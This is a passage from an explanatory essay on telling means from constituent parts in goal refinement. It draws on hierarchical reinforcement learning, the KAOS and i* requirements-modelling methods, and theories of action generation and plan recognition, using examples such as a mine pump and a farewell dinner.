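Suppose an agent has records of many farewell dinners, and all the successful ones had a booked table and a speech. Both would score highly, because a state can accompany success by causing it, like the table, or by being part of it, like the speech. Another method, by Stolle and Precup, looks for states that an agent visits while pursuing many different goals. This would probably favour the table, which is also useful for a birthday lunch or a meal with a client, over the speech, which is part of fewer occasions. States that help with many goals are also the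 subject of theorems about optimal policies and power. But the method doesn't reliably find means, since "meal shared" would come up just as often as the table and is part of all three occasions.

Klissarov and colleagues compare discovery methods by how far they help an agent to explore, to work out which decisions led to a result, and to reuse what it has learned. They therefore judge an option by its usefulness to the agent, whether or not its subgoal is part of the task. This is reasonable if the reward function is complete, because the agent then doesn't need to find out what the task consists of.

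According to the review, it is still not clear what makes a hierarchy useful. A suitable hierarchy supplied by a human expert can make learning much easier, while a poorly matched one can slow it down or rule out the best policy. For example, an agent with a ready-made skill for opening doors has much less to learn, but it may get stuck at a door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. Discovering a hierarchy can also take more data and computation than solving the problem without one, so it is worthwhile mainly when the agent can use the hierarchy on many tasks or draw on existing knowledge, such as recorded data or a language model. Hierarchical agents typically trade some performance for the ability to learn from less experience.

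Some recent systems don't represent options separately. Klissarov and colleagues note that a single neural network can behave hierarchically with its options or goals only implicit in its parameters. Such a network has no link to inspect and no pseudo-reward to compare with the original reward. One could still apply the bypass test by giving the agent a shorter way to its goal and seeing whether it goes to the doorway anyway.

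## When do subgoals refine a goal in the KAOS requirements method?

Each link in a KAOS goal model represents a claim that the goal holds if its subgoals do, and an engineer can check that claim. KAOS is short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied". The objectives are those of a whole system, including the people and devices around the software, such as the drivers and signals on a railway.

### From goals to requirements

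Goals range from broad aims, such as "serve more passengers", to technical details, such as "acceleration command delivered on time". Engineers often find their first goals by searching existing documents for phrases like "in order to". According to van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, they then find subgoals by asking HOW to satisfy a goal, and parent goals by asking WHY it matters.

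His main example is a train control system for the San Francisco Bay Area. One of its goals is that a train should always stay far enough behind the train in front to avoid hitting it if it stops suddenly. Asking WHY gives the parent goal of avoiding collisions. Asking HOW gives three subgoals: the control system commands safe speeds and accelerations, trains respond safely to the commands, and the train in front doesn't stop suddenly.

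The answer to a HOW question can be a constituent of the goal or a means to it. If someone asks the assistant how it will hold Ana's dinner, it could naturally answer "with a meal and a speech" or "by booking a table." WHY questions don't distinguish constituents from means either, as with Vogler's salad.

KAOS attaches subgoals to a goal in two ways. In an *AND-refinement*, satisfying all the subgoals is enough to satisfy the goal. An *OR-refinement* offers alternatives, any one of which is enough. Devroey (2010), in *Building a bridge between goal-oriented requirements with KAOS and event-B system specifications*, gives the example of keeping people informed about events. One alternative is to register their email addresses and email them about each event, and the other is to register their mobile numbers and text them. Each alternative is an AND-refinement. The restaurant and the garden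 would be alternatives for Ana's dinner in the same way.

Refinement stops when each remaining goal can be assigned to a single *agent*, which can be a person, a device or a program. A goal assigned to the new software becomes a *requirement*, and a goal assigned to an agent in its environment becomes an *expectation*, which the software can't enforce. Agents must be able to monitor and control the quantities in their goals. For example, a program can't directly control the water level in a mine, but it can control the signal it sends to a pump. People's goals for software usually concern the world outside it, so engineers can seldom derive a requirement from a broad goal without relying on some causal step.

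Matulevičius and Heymans (2005), in *Analysis of KAOS Meta-model*, describe a single refinement link for all of this. It connects a goal to a set of subgoals that contribute to satisfying it, possibly with the help of facts about the environment. A modeller can name a refinement as one of several alternatives and record whether it is complete, but neither label concerns whether the subgoals are means or parts. (The i* modelling language, which belongs to the same field, originally had two links.)

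### The entailment condition

To check that the requirements are complete, an engineer has to show for each goal *g* that

*R*, *As*, *D* ⊨ *g* and *R*, *As*, *D* ⊭ false.

*R* is the set of requirements, *As* the assumptions about the environment, including expectations, and *D* the *domain properties*, facts that hold however the system behaves. The symbol ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true in every situation where all the statements on its left are true. The second half of the condition requires the statements on the left to be consistent, because contradictory statements would entail any goal.

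van Lamsweerde, in *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, uses the goal that train doors stay closed while the train is moving. The table sets out an argument for it. He supplies the requirement and the domain property, and the argument also needs the two expectations.

| Statement | Kind | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The door state is "closed" while the measured speed isn't zero | Requirement | Train control software |
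| The measured speed is zero only if the real speed is zero | Expectation | Speed sensor |
| Doors are shut whenever the door state is "closed" | Expectation | Door mechanism |
| A train is moving if and only if its speed isn't zero | Domain property | Nobody |

If a train is moving, its real speed isn't zero, so the measured speed isn't zero either. The software therefore sets the door state to "closed", and the doors are shut.

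Devroey applies the same condition to each AND-refinement, with the subgoals in place of the requirements, and adds a *minimality* condition that the subgoals would no longer guarantee the goal if any one were missing. In Ana's case, this would rule out the thank-you note to the chef, since the dinner can take place without it. It would keep the speech, and also the booked table if the restaurant turns away people who haven't booked. So the subgoals that remain can still either specify part of the goal or be a means to it.

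### Milestones and cases

Many goals concern what happens over time, so KAOS states them in *temporal logic*, which adds operators like these to ordinary logic:

| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ◊*P* | *P* holds sooner or later |
| □*P* | *P* always holds |
| ○*P* | *P* holds in the next state |
| *P* W *Q* | *P* holds unless and until *Q* does |
| *P* ⇒ *Q* | □(*P* → *Q*): at any time, if *P* holds then so does *Q* |

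An *Achieve* goal typically has the form *P* ⇒ ◊*Q*, which means that whenever *P* holds, *Q* must eventually hold. A *Maintain* goal requires a property to hold whenever some condition holds, while an *Avoid* goal requires the property not to hold under such a condition.

Proving refinements from scratch is laborious, so KAOS has a library of *refinement patterns* that researchers have already proved correct. An engineer only has to match the goals to a pattern. In the *milestone pattern*, the goal *P* ⇒ ◊*Q* has two subgoals:

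*P* ⇒ ◊*R* and *R* ⇒ ◊*Q*

If *P* holds now, the first subgoal ensures that the milestone *R* will eventually hold. The second subgoal applies at all times, so once *R* holds, *Q* will eventually hold. The proof needs no domain properties.

Let *P* be "the manager has asked for a dinner" and *Q* be "meal shared and speech given". The milestone *R* can be a means to *Q*, such as "table booked", or a constituent of *Q*, such as "meal shared", and the proof is the same in both cases.

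The *case pattern* is more complicated. Van Lamsweerde illustrates it with a railway line divided into blocks, where the goal is that every train moves on to the next block:

On(*tr*, *b*) ⇒ ◊On(*tr*, *b*+1)

Two subgoals come to mind easily. The first covers the case where the next block's signal shows "go", and the second ensures that this case arises:

- On(*tr*, *b*) ∧ Go(*b*+1) ⇒ ◊On(*tr*, *b*+1)
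- On(*tr*, *b*) ⇒ ◊Go(*b*+1)

These aren't enough, because the train might leave its block in the wrong direction before the signal changes, and then the first subgoal wouldn't apply to it. Matching the two subgoals to the pattern reveals a missing third one, that the train waits where it is until it reaches the next block:

- On(*tr*, *b*) ⇒ On(*tr*, *b*) W On(*tr*, *b*+1)

When the signal changes, the train is either still on block *b* and will move on, or already on the next block.

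These three subgoals relate to the goal in different ways. Moving on when the signal shows "go" is a constituent of the goal, because trains that always move on must also do so in this case. Changing the signal is a means, and a railway worker with a flag could replace it. Waiting is also a means, because a train that backed out and reached the next block by another track would still satisfy the original goal. The pattern guarantees that the three subgoals are sufficient together, but it doesn't record these differences.

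### The mine pump

Water seeps into a mine and collects in a sump, and a pump has to remove it before the mine floods. Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals*, refine the goal Avoid[MineOverflowed] into Maintain[PumpOnWhenHighWater], which says that if the water level is high, the pump's motor is on in the next state:

WaterLevel ≥ High ⇒ ○ Motor = On

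They refine this in turn into three subgoals. The table classifies all four links.

| Goal | Subgoal | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| MineOverflowed (avoid) | PumpOnWhenHighWater | Instrumental: a running pump removes water |
| PumpOnWhenHighWater | HighWaterDetected | Instrumental: the sensor's signal makes the controller act |
| PumpOnWhenHighWater | PumpSwitchOnWhenHighWaterDetected | Instrumental: the switch starts the motor |
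| PumpOnWhenHighWater | PumpOnWhenPumpSwitchOn | Instrumental: the motor has to respond to the switch |

The last three also count as means under the bypass test. If a miner always started the pump by hand when the water rose, the sensor, controller and switch would no longer matter for this goal.

The formal version of the middle subgoal is

HighWaterFlag = On ⇒ ○ PumpSwitch = On.

If the sensor and the motor both respond at once, the proof is short. High water sets the flag, the flag turns the switch on in the next state, and the switch starts the motor in that same state. If the sensor took one state longer, the motor would start too late and the entailment would fail. So the check depends on timing, but it does not consider that every step is causal.

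The top of the tree can look different. In Devroey's version, Maintain[SafeMine] has two subgoals, keeping the people in the mine safe and keeping its devices correct and operational. The first is part of what it means for a mine to be safe. The second is harder to classify, because working pumps and sensors are a means of protecting the miners, but the owner may also count undamaged equipment as part of a safe mine.

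### Why entailment can't separate means from parts

The link from avoiding a flood to running the pump depends on a domain property, roughly that a running pump removes water faster than it comes in. That is a causal law. The domain property about trains, that a train is moving if and only if its speed isn't zero, only explains what "moving" means. If we replace "doors closed while the train is moving" with "doors closed while its speed isn't zero", we have restated the goal, not found a means to it. Yet both refinements have the form

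*G*₁, *D* ⊨ *G*

and both pass the check. KAOS classifies the two domain properties together because both hold regardless of what the software does.

Looking for refinements that need a causal law from *D* does not reliably find the instrumental links. The proof of the milestone pattern uses nothing from *D*, even when the pattern describes a causal chain, because the second subgoal already asserts the causal step. For example, "Whenever a table is booked, a meal and a speech follow" is a claim about what bookings lead to, but it appears in the model as something to achieve.

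The mine pump example has a causal step of this kind, PumpOnWhenPumpSwitchOn. An engineer who wants to assign responsibility for the motor will make it an expectation on the pump. Another engineer might write "motors start when their switches are on" as an assumption about the environment and leave it out of the subgoals. The proof and the pump would be the same either way. Counting the causal laws in *D* would therefore measure the modeller's habits as much as the relation between the goals.

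This limit applies to logical consequence in general and is not a mistake in KAOS. Statements entail a goal if the goal could not fail while they held. Once we have written down enough about how the world works, the statement that a table is booked can therefore entail the goal, just as a definition can.

### From safe transport to something checkable

KAOS also includes *soft goals*, which have no clear-cut test for whether they are satisfied. In the train example, Van Lamsweerde's first diagram places three checkable goals under the soft goal "safe transport": trains don't enter closed gates, they stay within the speed limit for their section of track, and they keep the worst-case stopping distance from the train in front.

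The WHY question about stopping distances clarifies the structure by inserting a further goal, avoiding collisions. Going from safe transport to avoiding collisions is clearly specificatory refinement, because having no collisions is part of what safe transport is, rather than a cause of it.

The next step, from avoiding collisions to keeping the stopping distance, is best treated as part specification and part means. Two trains with a gap between them are by definition not touching, so keeping some gap at every moment specifies what it is to avoid a collision. The railway requires a gap as long as the stopping distance because trains take time to brake, and better brakes would allow a shorter one. The extra length is therefore a means, since a long gap at noon helps ensure that there is still some gap a minute later.

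Soft goals can have means as well. "Serve more passengers" and "new tracks added" are both soft goals in the same diagram, and new tracks would help a railway carry more people. So we can't treat every subgoal of a soft goal as a specification of it.

The entailment condition is little help with soft goals such as "safe transport", which have no formal definition that subgoals could be proved to entail. KAOS borrows a weaker notion, *satisficing*, from another framework. Subgoals satisfice a soft goal if they achieve it within acceptable limits, and each can contribute to it positively or negatively. Engineers can use these contributions to compare designs. Choosing the subgoals also specifies what safe transport means, and if the team forgets to include keeping the doors closed, it will not find the omission by proving things about gates, speeds and distances.

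### Does the method need anything more than sufficiency?

Requirements engineers can reasonably reply that they don't need to classify each link between a goal and a subgoal as a means or a part. Their job is to make sure a system built to the requirements will meet its goals, and the pump controller has to work whichever we call it. By 2001, van Lamsweerde had reported 11 industrial projects that used KAOS, most with between 50 and 100 goals and requirements. Labeling every link in a model of that size would take time, and the proofs wouldn't use the labels.

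This is a good defence of the entailment condition as a test of completeness, but it is less convincing when people use the goal model to decide what may change. Van Lamsweerde says that higher-level goals are more stable than requirements, because a requirement is only one way of achieving a goal. That is true of the pump, which a better drainage system could replace. But a constituent of a goal can also be near the bottom of the tree. If the assistant assigns "speech given" to Tom, it becomes a single-agent goal at the lowest level, alongside "table booked". That position gives no reason to think the speech is more replaceable than the dinner.

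Conflicts between goals raise the same issue. The mine also contains methane, and the pump must not run while the methane level is critical, because it could cause an explosion. This requirement conflicts with running the pump at high water only when both levels are critical at once. KAOS can detect such a conflict and offer ways of weakening one of the goals. Which goal to weaken depends on what each is for. Pumping is a means to keeping the miners safe, so it makes sense to stop the pump and evacuate the mine, which is why Devroey's problem statement includes an alarm. An engineer who treated pumping as part of the end would find that choice much harder.

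### What obstacle analysis recovers

van Lamsweerde, in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, blames poor risk analysis for many missing requirements, and thinks people are naturally inclined to imagine over-ideal systems. *Obstacle analysis* is the KAOS remedy. An obstacle *O* to a goal *G* is a condition that meets three requirements:

1. *O*, *D* ⊨ ¬*G*: given the domain properties, the obstacle means that the goal fails.
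2. *D* ⊭ ¬*O*: the domain properties don't rule the obstacle out.
3. The environment could behave in a way that brings the obstacle about.

In the train system, a command might go out late, reach the wrong train or arrive corrupted. One response is to calculate accelerations on board the train. Another is to have the train brake fully if its latest information is too old.

The most revealing obstacle for the mine is heavy rain that brings water in faster than the pump can remove it. The mine then floods even though the sensor, controller, switch and motor all work. Every subgoal can be satisfied while the goal fails only if the refinement relied on a false assumption about the world. When subgoals truly specify a goal, as a meal, Ana's team-mates and a speech specify a farewell dinner, satisfying them all is enough to achieve it, with no such assumption needed.

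Looking for such failures can therefore reveal hidden causal assumptions, but only if the engineer is willing to question *D*. If *D* contains an unqualified law that a running pump removes water faster than it comes in, the rain contradicts *D* and doesn't count as an obstacle. The engineer first has to restrict the law to inflows below the pump's capacity. Heavier inflows then become a possible obstacle, and the mine may need a second pump.

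Ulfat-Bunyadi, Gol Mohammadi and Heisel write in *Supporting the Systematic Goal Refinement in KAOS using the Six-Variable Model* that KAOS gives developers little help in making such assumptions explicit. Their method for control systems distinguishes the quantity a device controls from the quantity people want to influence, and has the developer write down the assumption that controlling the first will influence the second as desired. For the mine, these would be the pump's motor and the water level, so the developer would state the causal law separately, where someone could question it.

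Obstacle analysis helps less when a subgoal itself fails. Formally, "the restaurant is closed" and "nobody is willing to speak" are both obstacles to Ana's dinner. The standard responses include substituting another goal, finding another agent and weakening the goal. By the breakdown test, substitution is the right response to the closed restaurant, but a missing speech is a matter for the manager. The goal model doesn't show this difference because it has the same link in both cases.

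## What happened when the i* modelling language merged its two links?

KAOS uses the same link for Ana's speech as for her booked table. The i* language (pronounced "i star"), also from requirements engineering, started in 1995 with two links, one for means and ends and one for the components of a task. In 2016, i* researchers replaced both with a single link called *refinement*.

### Yu's two links

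Eric Yu designed i* because the usual diagrams of business processes showed what people do but not why. Yu explains in his doctoral thesis, *Modelling Strategic Relationships for Process Reengineering*, that an i* diagram shows one or more *actors* and what each wants. A *goal* is a condition the actor would like to achieve, and a *task* is a particular way of doing something. The diagrams also include *resources*, such as documents, and *softgoals*, which are like the soft goals in KAOS.

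A *means-ends link* connects an end to a means, which is usually a task. An end can have several of these links, each to a different alternative. A *task-decomposition link* connects a task to one of its components, which can be any of the four kinds of element.

Yu's main example is a claims manager at a health insurance company, who has to approve treatments in advance. The table describes part of her diagram, starting at the top.

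| Upper element | Lower element | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of treatment (resource) | Approve treatment (task) | Means-ends |
| Approve treatment (task) | Treatment be assessed (goal) | Task decomposition |
| Approve treatment (task) | Sign approval document (task) | Task decomposition |
| Treatment be assessed (goal) | Let the claims clerk assess it (task) | Means-ends |
| Treatment be assessed (goal) | Assess it herself (task) | Means-ends |

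Ana's dinner would have the same structure. The goal "farewell dinner held" would have means-ends links to two tasks, holding it at the restaurant and holding it in the garden. The restaurant task would have decomposition links to booking a table and giving the speech. So even with two types of link, the diagram would not separate the booking from the speech.

The means-ends link was also broader than its name suggests. Yu allowed it to connect two tasks when one is a special case of the other, as paying by MasterCard is a special case of paying. He also allowed it to connect a goal to a set of subgoals that together make it up. The first use is a specification, and the second can be a list of constituents. Yu's two links mostly distinguished alternatives from components.

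Yu had another way of showing how much a component matters. If a component is *committed*, the actor believes that this way of reaching the end will fail without it. If it is *open*, its failure would do some harm but might not make this way fail. A component that another actor provides can also be *critical* if the actor has no other way to succeed. The restaurant's table would be committed but not critical, because the assistant could use the garden. Tom's speech would be critical if both plans included a speech and nobody else would give one. Criticality resembles the bypass test, but a means can be critical too. If the assistant could send invitations through only one messaging service, that service would be critical to both plans.

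### How the dialects came to differ

Other researchers adapted i*, and their versions used the links differently. LIP6's *Guideline*, from a computer science laboratory in Paris, describes Tropos, a method based on i* that treats means-end analysis and AND/OR decomposition as separate techniques. By contrast, the University of Toronto's *(Optional) i* Refresher*, a study handout, has a single entry for "Or Decomposition (Means-Ends)".

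Researchers don't even agree about what one dialect, GRL, contains. Guizzardi, Franch and colleagues, in *Using a Foundational Ontology to Investigate the Semantics Behind the Concepts*, say that GRL doesn't allow OR-decomposition. Bernabé, Souza and colleagues, in *GORO 2.0*, say that GRL introduced a distinction between exclusive and inclusive OR-decomposition in 2010. They may be describing different versions. Guizzardi and colleagues add that the same modeller very often uses the same link with different meanings in two diagrams.

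One response was to accept the disagreement. In *iStar 2011*, workshop proceedings edited by Castro, Franch and colleagues, Carlos Cares and Xavier Franch describe a file format for exchanging i* diagrams that doesn't assume shared meanings. They cite the philosopher Thomas Kuhn to support the idea that researchers can work together before they agree on their concepts. Franch also took part in an attempt to settle what the links mean.

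### Means, alternatives and side effects

That attempt used a *foundational ontology*, a general account of basic categories such as events, agents and situations. Guizzardi, Franch and colleagues, in *Ontological Distinctions between Means-End and Contribution Links in the i* Framework* (2013), treat a goal as a proposition that somebody intends to make true. A situation, which can be real or imagined, satisfies the goal if the proposition is true in it. In an AND-decomposition, exactly the situations that satisfy all the subgoals satisfy the goal *G*:

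*G* ⇔ *G*₁ ∧ *G*₂ ∧ … ∧ *G*ₙ

In an OR-decomposition, exactly the situations that satisfy at least one subgoal satisfy *G*.

The AND condition is stricter than the entailment condition in KAOS because the goal must also guarantee each subgoal. "Table booked" fails because a dinner in the garden satisfies "farewell dinner held" without a booking. "Meal shared" and "speech given" pass as long as the manager's end includes a speech. The definition therefore includes something like the bypass test, though the result depends on which situations the modeller considers. If the modeller assumed that every possible dinner needed a booking, "table booked" would pass too.

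A means-end link, on this analysis, starts from an action. An action *achieves* a goal if it results in a situation that satisfies the goal. It *deliberately* achieves the goal if, in addition, the agent's reason for the action was an intention whose content implies the goal. Guizzardi and colleagues use this to separate two links:

- *means-end*: the action deliberately achieves the goal
- *make-contribution*: the action achieves the goal, but not deliberately.

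In their example, a passenger takes a pill to prevent car sickness, and the pill also makes the passenger fall asleep. The pill achieves both "car sickness prevented" and "asleep", but the passenger took it only for the first. So taking the pill has a means-end link to the first and a make-contribution link to the second, which is a side effect. If the passenger had also wanted to sleep through the journey, both links would be means-end links, although the pill would work in the same way.

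This account distinguishes a means from a side effect well, but it doesn't classify every means. Booking a table doesn't achieve the dinner, because the dinner hasn't happened just after the booking, so the booking has a means-end link to "table booked" but not to the dinner. Eating together and giving the speech do achieve "farewell dinner held", so they count as a means to that goal, even though they are what holding the dinner consists of.

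For softgoals, Guizzardi and colleagues add the agent who judges whether a situation satisfies the goal. Two reasonable people could disagree about whether Ana got a good send-off, so an action could achieve that softgoal according to one and not the other.

### One link in place of two

The *iStar 2.0 Language Guide* (Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff, 2016) sets out a core language that the i* community had been discussing since 2014. Newcomers found i* difficult to learn, teachers had no shared material, and practitioners had no established reference. The guide gives "ease of adoption" as the reason for having a single refinement link, and Horkoff's slides, *iStar 2.0*, likewise call it "a single relationship for simplicity". Franch had also worked on the ontological analysis, so at least one member of the group knew the earlier distinctions well.

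As in KAOS, a refinement is either AND or OR. Its exact meaning depends on what it connects:

| Parent and child | AND-refinement | OR-refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, with a goal below | The child is part of the state that the parent describes | Achieving the child is one way to fulfil the parent |
| Goal, with a task below | The child is a subtask that the actor must carry out | The child is a "means" to the parent |
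| Task, with a task below | The child is part of the parent task | The child is one way to carry out the parent task |
| Task, with a goal below | Analysing the parent task reveals the child | The same, and the child may replace the parent task |

The merger kept most of what Yu's two links expressed. Readers can still see which elements are goals and which are tasks, and the AND/OR marker still separates components from alternatives. But the marker doesn't distinguish parts of a task from means to it. The booking and the speech would both be AND-refinements of the restaurant task, just as both had decomposition links before.

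The side effect is harder to show in iStar 2.0. A task can now have a contribution link only to a *quality*, an attribute such as speed or cost, and can link to a goal only through refinement. If a modeller draws "asleep" as a goal and links the pill to it, the pill looks like a means to falling asleep. The modeller could instead add a quality such as "alertness" and show that the pill hurts it.

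Two other links in iStar 2.0 help here. *Qualification* connects a quality to the thing it describes. In the guide's travel expenses example, "no errors" qualifies "request prepared". A request prepared without errors is a more specific version of a request prepared, so this link can express a specification. The manager's wish to surprise Ana could qualify the dinner in the same way. *Needed-by* connects a resource to a task that requires it, so the modeller could draw the restaurant table as a resource for eating together. The table would then at least have a different link from the speech, although needed-by doesn't record why the task requires the resource.

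### Does one link have too many meanings?

Bernabé, Negri and colleagues (2019), in *Using GORO to provide ontological interpretations of iStar constructs*, object that refinement is a case of construct overload, where one symbol stands for several different relations. They think this simplifies the notation but can confuse people about what a diagram means. They propose interpreting each kind of refinement using GORO, an ontology of goal modelling.

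They treat the refinement of a goal into other goals as a logical relation, as in the 2013 analysis. An OR-refinement of a goal into tasks is an *operationalisation*, meaning that carrying out the task may produce a situation that satisfies the goal. If a goal has an AND-refinement into tasks, they assume that the modeller has left out a complex task between the goal and those tasks. For example, a diagram that connected "farewell dinner held" directly to booking a table and giving the speech would be missing the task "hold the dinner at the restaurant". Adding that task makes the diagram clearer, but the booking and the speech are still components of it.

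They also argue that a task shouldn't have goals below it, because a process can't have propositions as parts. If analysing a task reveals a new goal, they prefer to put the goal in a separate model. This seems too strict. Yu's claims manager has to get the treatment assessed as part of approving it, and drawing this as a goal leaves open who will assess it. A modeller could avoid the objection by reading the element as "get the treatment assessed", which is a process. BDI plans similarly list achievement subgoals alongside actions.

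The complaint about overload is more persuasive, but it applies to more than iStar 2.0. Bernabé and colleagues find the same problem in Techne, another requirements language, which uses one inference relation both to break a goal into subgoals and to connect it to tasks. Yu's means-ends link also covered several relations, so returning to his notation wouldn't solve the problem.

There is a reasonable case for the simpler language. Distinguishing two links is useful only if the people who draw and read the diagrams agree on the difference, and i* users often didn't. A single link is also easy to build into software. The modelling tool Creative Leaf allows refinement between goals and tasks in every combination, including the one that Bernabé, Negri and colleagues reject. They acknowledge that the language must balance simplicity against loss of meaning, and that the right balance is hard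 to find.

### Could modellers tell the old links apart?

In 2015, a year before the merger, Gomes Júnior, Guizzardi and colleagues tested whether seven guidelines based on the ontological analysis helped students complete i* diagrams (*An Empirical Study to validate the Use of Ontological Guidelines*). The guidelines included using decomposition only between elements of the same kind and means-end links only between elements of different kinds.

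The students first filled in the blanks in a diagram using ordinary guidance from the i* wiki. The researchers then randomly divided them into two groups to complete a second diagram. Only the experimental group received the new guidelines. One question was whether the element "provide gift wrapping solution" was a goal or a plan. Another was whether two ways of providing it, a wrapping stand and letting vendors wrap the gifts, should have means-end or OR-decomposition links.

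The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first run had 24 participants, eight of them postgraduates, and the second had 30 final-year undergraduates.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers before, control group | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Average correct answers before, experimental group | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Average correct answers after, control group | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| Average correct answers after, experimental group | 11.0 | 9.3 |
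| Mann-Whitney *U* for the second diagram | 23 | 65 |
| Critical value at the 5% level | 37 | 64 |

A *U* below the critical value means the difference between the groups is statistically significant. The guidelines made a significant difference in the first run but not in the second, where *U* was 65 and the critical value was 64. Gomes Júnior and colleagues conclude that the guidelines help more experienced modellers. That is possible, but the experimental group did better in both runs, and such a narrow miss is weak evidence that undergraduates don't benefit. Almost nobody in the first run had used i* before either.

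It is also unclear how much better the diagrams were. The same people wrote the guidelines and designed the exercise, so higher scores may partly show that students had learned to give the answers the guidelines recommend. The researchers suggest a better test, in which students would draw diagrams from scratch and the researchers would judge the results by criteria collected from i* experts.

In both runs, the questions students most often got wrong included some about means-end and contribution links, which the pill example was meant to clarify. This supports the case for a simpler language, since even a careful definition can be hard to apply. But the experiment tested only the old links, so it can't show whether students draw or understand diagrams better with the merged link.

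## Can a formal model mark causes and constituents separately?

Students found it hard to choose between the i* links even with written guidelines. A logical model might do better, because a researcher can define each relation exactly and work out what follows from the definition. Philosophers of action, AI researchers who infer people's plans and researchers who model decisions causally have all defined relations that approximate the distinction between a means and a part.

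### Doing one thing by doing another

In *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), Alvin Goldman studied the relation between two acts when someone does one by doing the other. He called this relation *generation* and distinguished four kinds.

| Kind of generation | What connects the two acts | Example from Ana's dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The first act has an effect, and the second act is producing that effect | Tom makes Ana laugh by telling a story |
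| Conventional | A rule or custom makes the first act count as the second | A team-mate toasts Ana by raising a glass |
| Simple | The circumstances alone make the first act amount to the second | By speaking for ten minutes, Tom speaks for longer than Ana's old boss |
| Augmentation | The second act is the first with a detail added | Tom speaks, and does so quietly |

The same movement can generate different acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of a woman who moves her head, either to indicate agreement or to shake an insect off her ear. Indicating agreement would be conventional generation, and shaking off the insect would be causal generation. In either case, philosophers disagree about whether she performs two acts or one act with two descriptions. Goldman thought there were two. *Actions and Events* (1975) takes a middle position, on which causal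 generation relates distinct acts but the other three kinds of generation don't.

That middle position fits the distinctness test well. Ana's laughter and Tom's story are distinct events, so the story is a means to the laughter. At this table, toasting Ana consists in raising a glass, so raising a glass isn't a means to toasting her. An assistant that goes from "toast Ana" to "raise a glass" has therefore made a specificatory refinement.

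Augmentation works in the opposite direction. When an assistant goes from "give a speech" to "give a short speech", the subgoal is the generated act, whereas the subgoal "raise a glass" is the generating one. So someone who knows which kind of generation connects two acts still needs to know which act is the goal.

*Ways and Means* rejects Goldman's account of the most basic actions but still calls generation "a useful concept". The concept also proved useful in AI. Pollack's *A Model of Plan Inference that Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors* describes SPIRIT, a small program that answered questions about computer mail. To give a helpful answer, SPIRIT had to work out what the user was trying to do and whether the plan would succeed.

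Pollack requires each act in a plan to play a role in it, either by generating another act or by *enabling* one act to generate another. Typing a delete command generates deleting the current message. Typing a command that makes message 15 the current one enables the delete command to generate deleting message 15. A generating act is enough for the generated act to take place, but after an enabling act the agent still has to do something else.

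Booking a table is an enabling act, because the team still has to turn up and eat. This improves on a list of subtasks because it distinguishes the booking's relation to the dinner from the relation between raising a glass and making a toast. But generation also covers some means. One of Pollack's users plans to change a file's permissions to stop a colleague from reading it. Another of her examples is asking a friend how she feels by saying "How are you doing?" The first act works through its effects and the second by convention, but both have the same relation, GEN, to what they generate.

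The speech is harder to place. Giving it doesn't generate holding the dinner, because a speech alone isn't a dinner, and it doesn't enable anything either. Strictly, then, it has no role in the plan. A modeller could get round this with Pollack's *conditional generation*:

CGEN(*α*, *β*, *C*)

A model can state that acts of type *α* generate acts of type *β* when condition *C* holds. For example, telephoning a hospital puts the caller in touch with a patient if the patient is there. The modeller could write that giving a speech generates holding a farewell dinner if the team has already shared a meal. The speech would then have a role, but the meal would become an enabling act like the booking, because it brings about the condition that the speech needs.

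Conditional generation is still helpful for checking plans. If the patient has gone home, SPIRIT's approach can identify and explain the false belief behind the user's plan. Pollack also points out that a hierarchical planning operator can be read as conditional generation, with *β* as the task, *α* as the body and *C* as the preconditions. That reading makes the operator's conditions explicit, but does not specify whether the body causes the task's result or constitutes the task.

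### Kinds of event and steps of an event

An observer can also infer plans from what people do. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, represents the observer's knowledge as an *event hierarchy* with two main sorts of axiom. An *abstraction axiom* states that every event of one type is also an event of a wider type:

MakeSpaghetti(*x*) → MakeNoodles(*x*)

A *decomposition axiom* lists the steps of an event:

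MakePastaDish(*x*) → MakeNoodles(step₁(*x*)) ∧ MakeSauce(step₂(*x*)) ∧ Boil(step₃(*x*)) ∧ *κ*

Here step₁(*x*) is one of the steps of event *x*, and *κ* is a list of constraints, for example that the cook boils the same noodles the cook made. The abstraction axiom has the same *x* on both sides, because making spaghetti *is* making noodles. The decomposition axiom relates *x* to other events, its steps.

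Kautz says that work on hierarchical planning often confuses abstraction with decomposition. A task network uses methods for both: one method might replace "make noodles" with "make spaghetti", and another might replace "make a pasta dish" with its three steps. In an event hierarchy for Ana's dinner, an abstraction axiom would link "restaurant dinner" to "farewell dinner", and a decomposition axiom would list the steps of the restaurant dinner. Yu's i* links also distinguish alternatives from components, though their definitions are less exact.

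This separates specifications from steps, but the booking and the speech are both steps. In one of Kautz's examples, hunting has two steps, getting a gun and going to the woods. Both come before the actual hunting, so they are means to it, yet the diagram links them to hunting with "has part" arrows. The constraints in *κ* add causal information, including preconditions (the cook must be in the kitchen) and effects (the dish is ready to eat afterwards). They apply to the whole event and don't sort its steps into means and parts.

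Kautz also uses the framework for medical diagnosis, with diseases in place of plans and symptoms in place of steps. A disease causes its symptoms, so the components are effects of the whole. In the hunting example, the components help bring the whole activity about. The logic works in both cases because a decomposition axiom requires only that certain other events occur whenever the main event does.

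An observer who only wants to recognise a plan does not need to separate causes from constituents, because both are evidence of the plan. If someone gets a gun, the observer can infer that they are going hunting or robbing a bank, assuming the hierarchy includes every plan that involves getting a gun. If the person then goes to a bank, robbery becomes the simplest explanation, although they might be cashing a cheque before going hunting. Similarly, a booked table and a half-written speech are both evidence that the team is planning a dinner.

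Horton and Hirst (1993) reverse the implication, so their rules list steps that are sufficient for an action. For example, taking the courses, passing the qualifying exam and writing the thesis together imply getting a PhD. The rule for Ana's dinner could leave out the booking, because a meal shared by the team and a speech by Tom are enough for a farewell dinner. But the rule would still be true if it also listed the booking. And a rule could list only causes, such as flicking a switch when the power is on, which is sufficient for lighting the room.

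### Operators that change the goal

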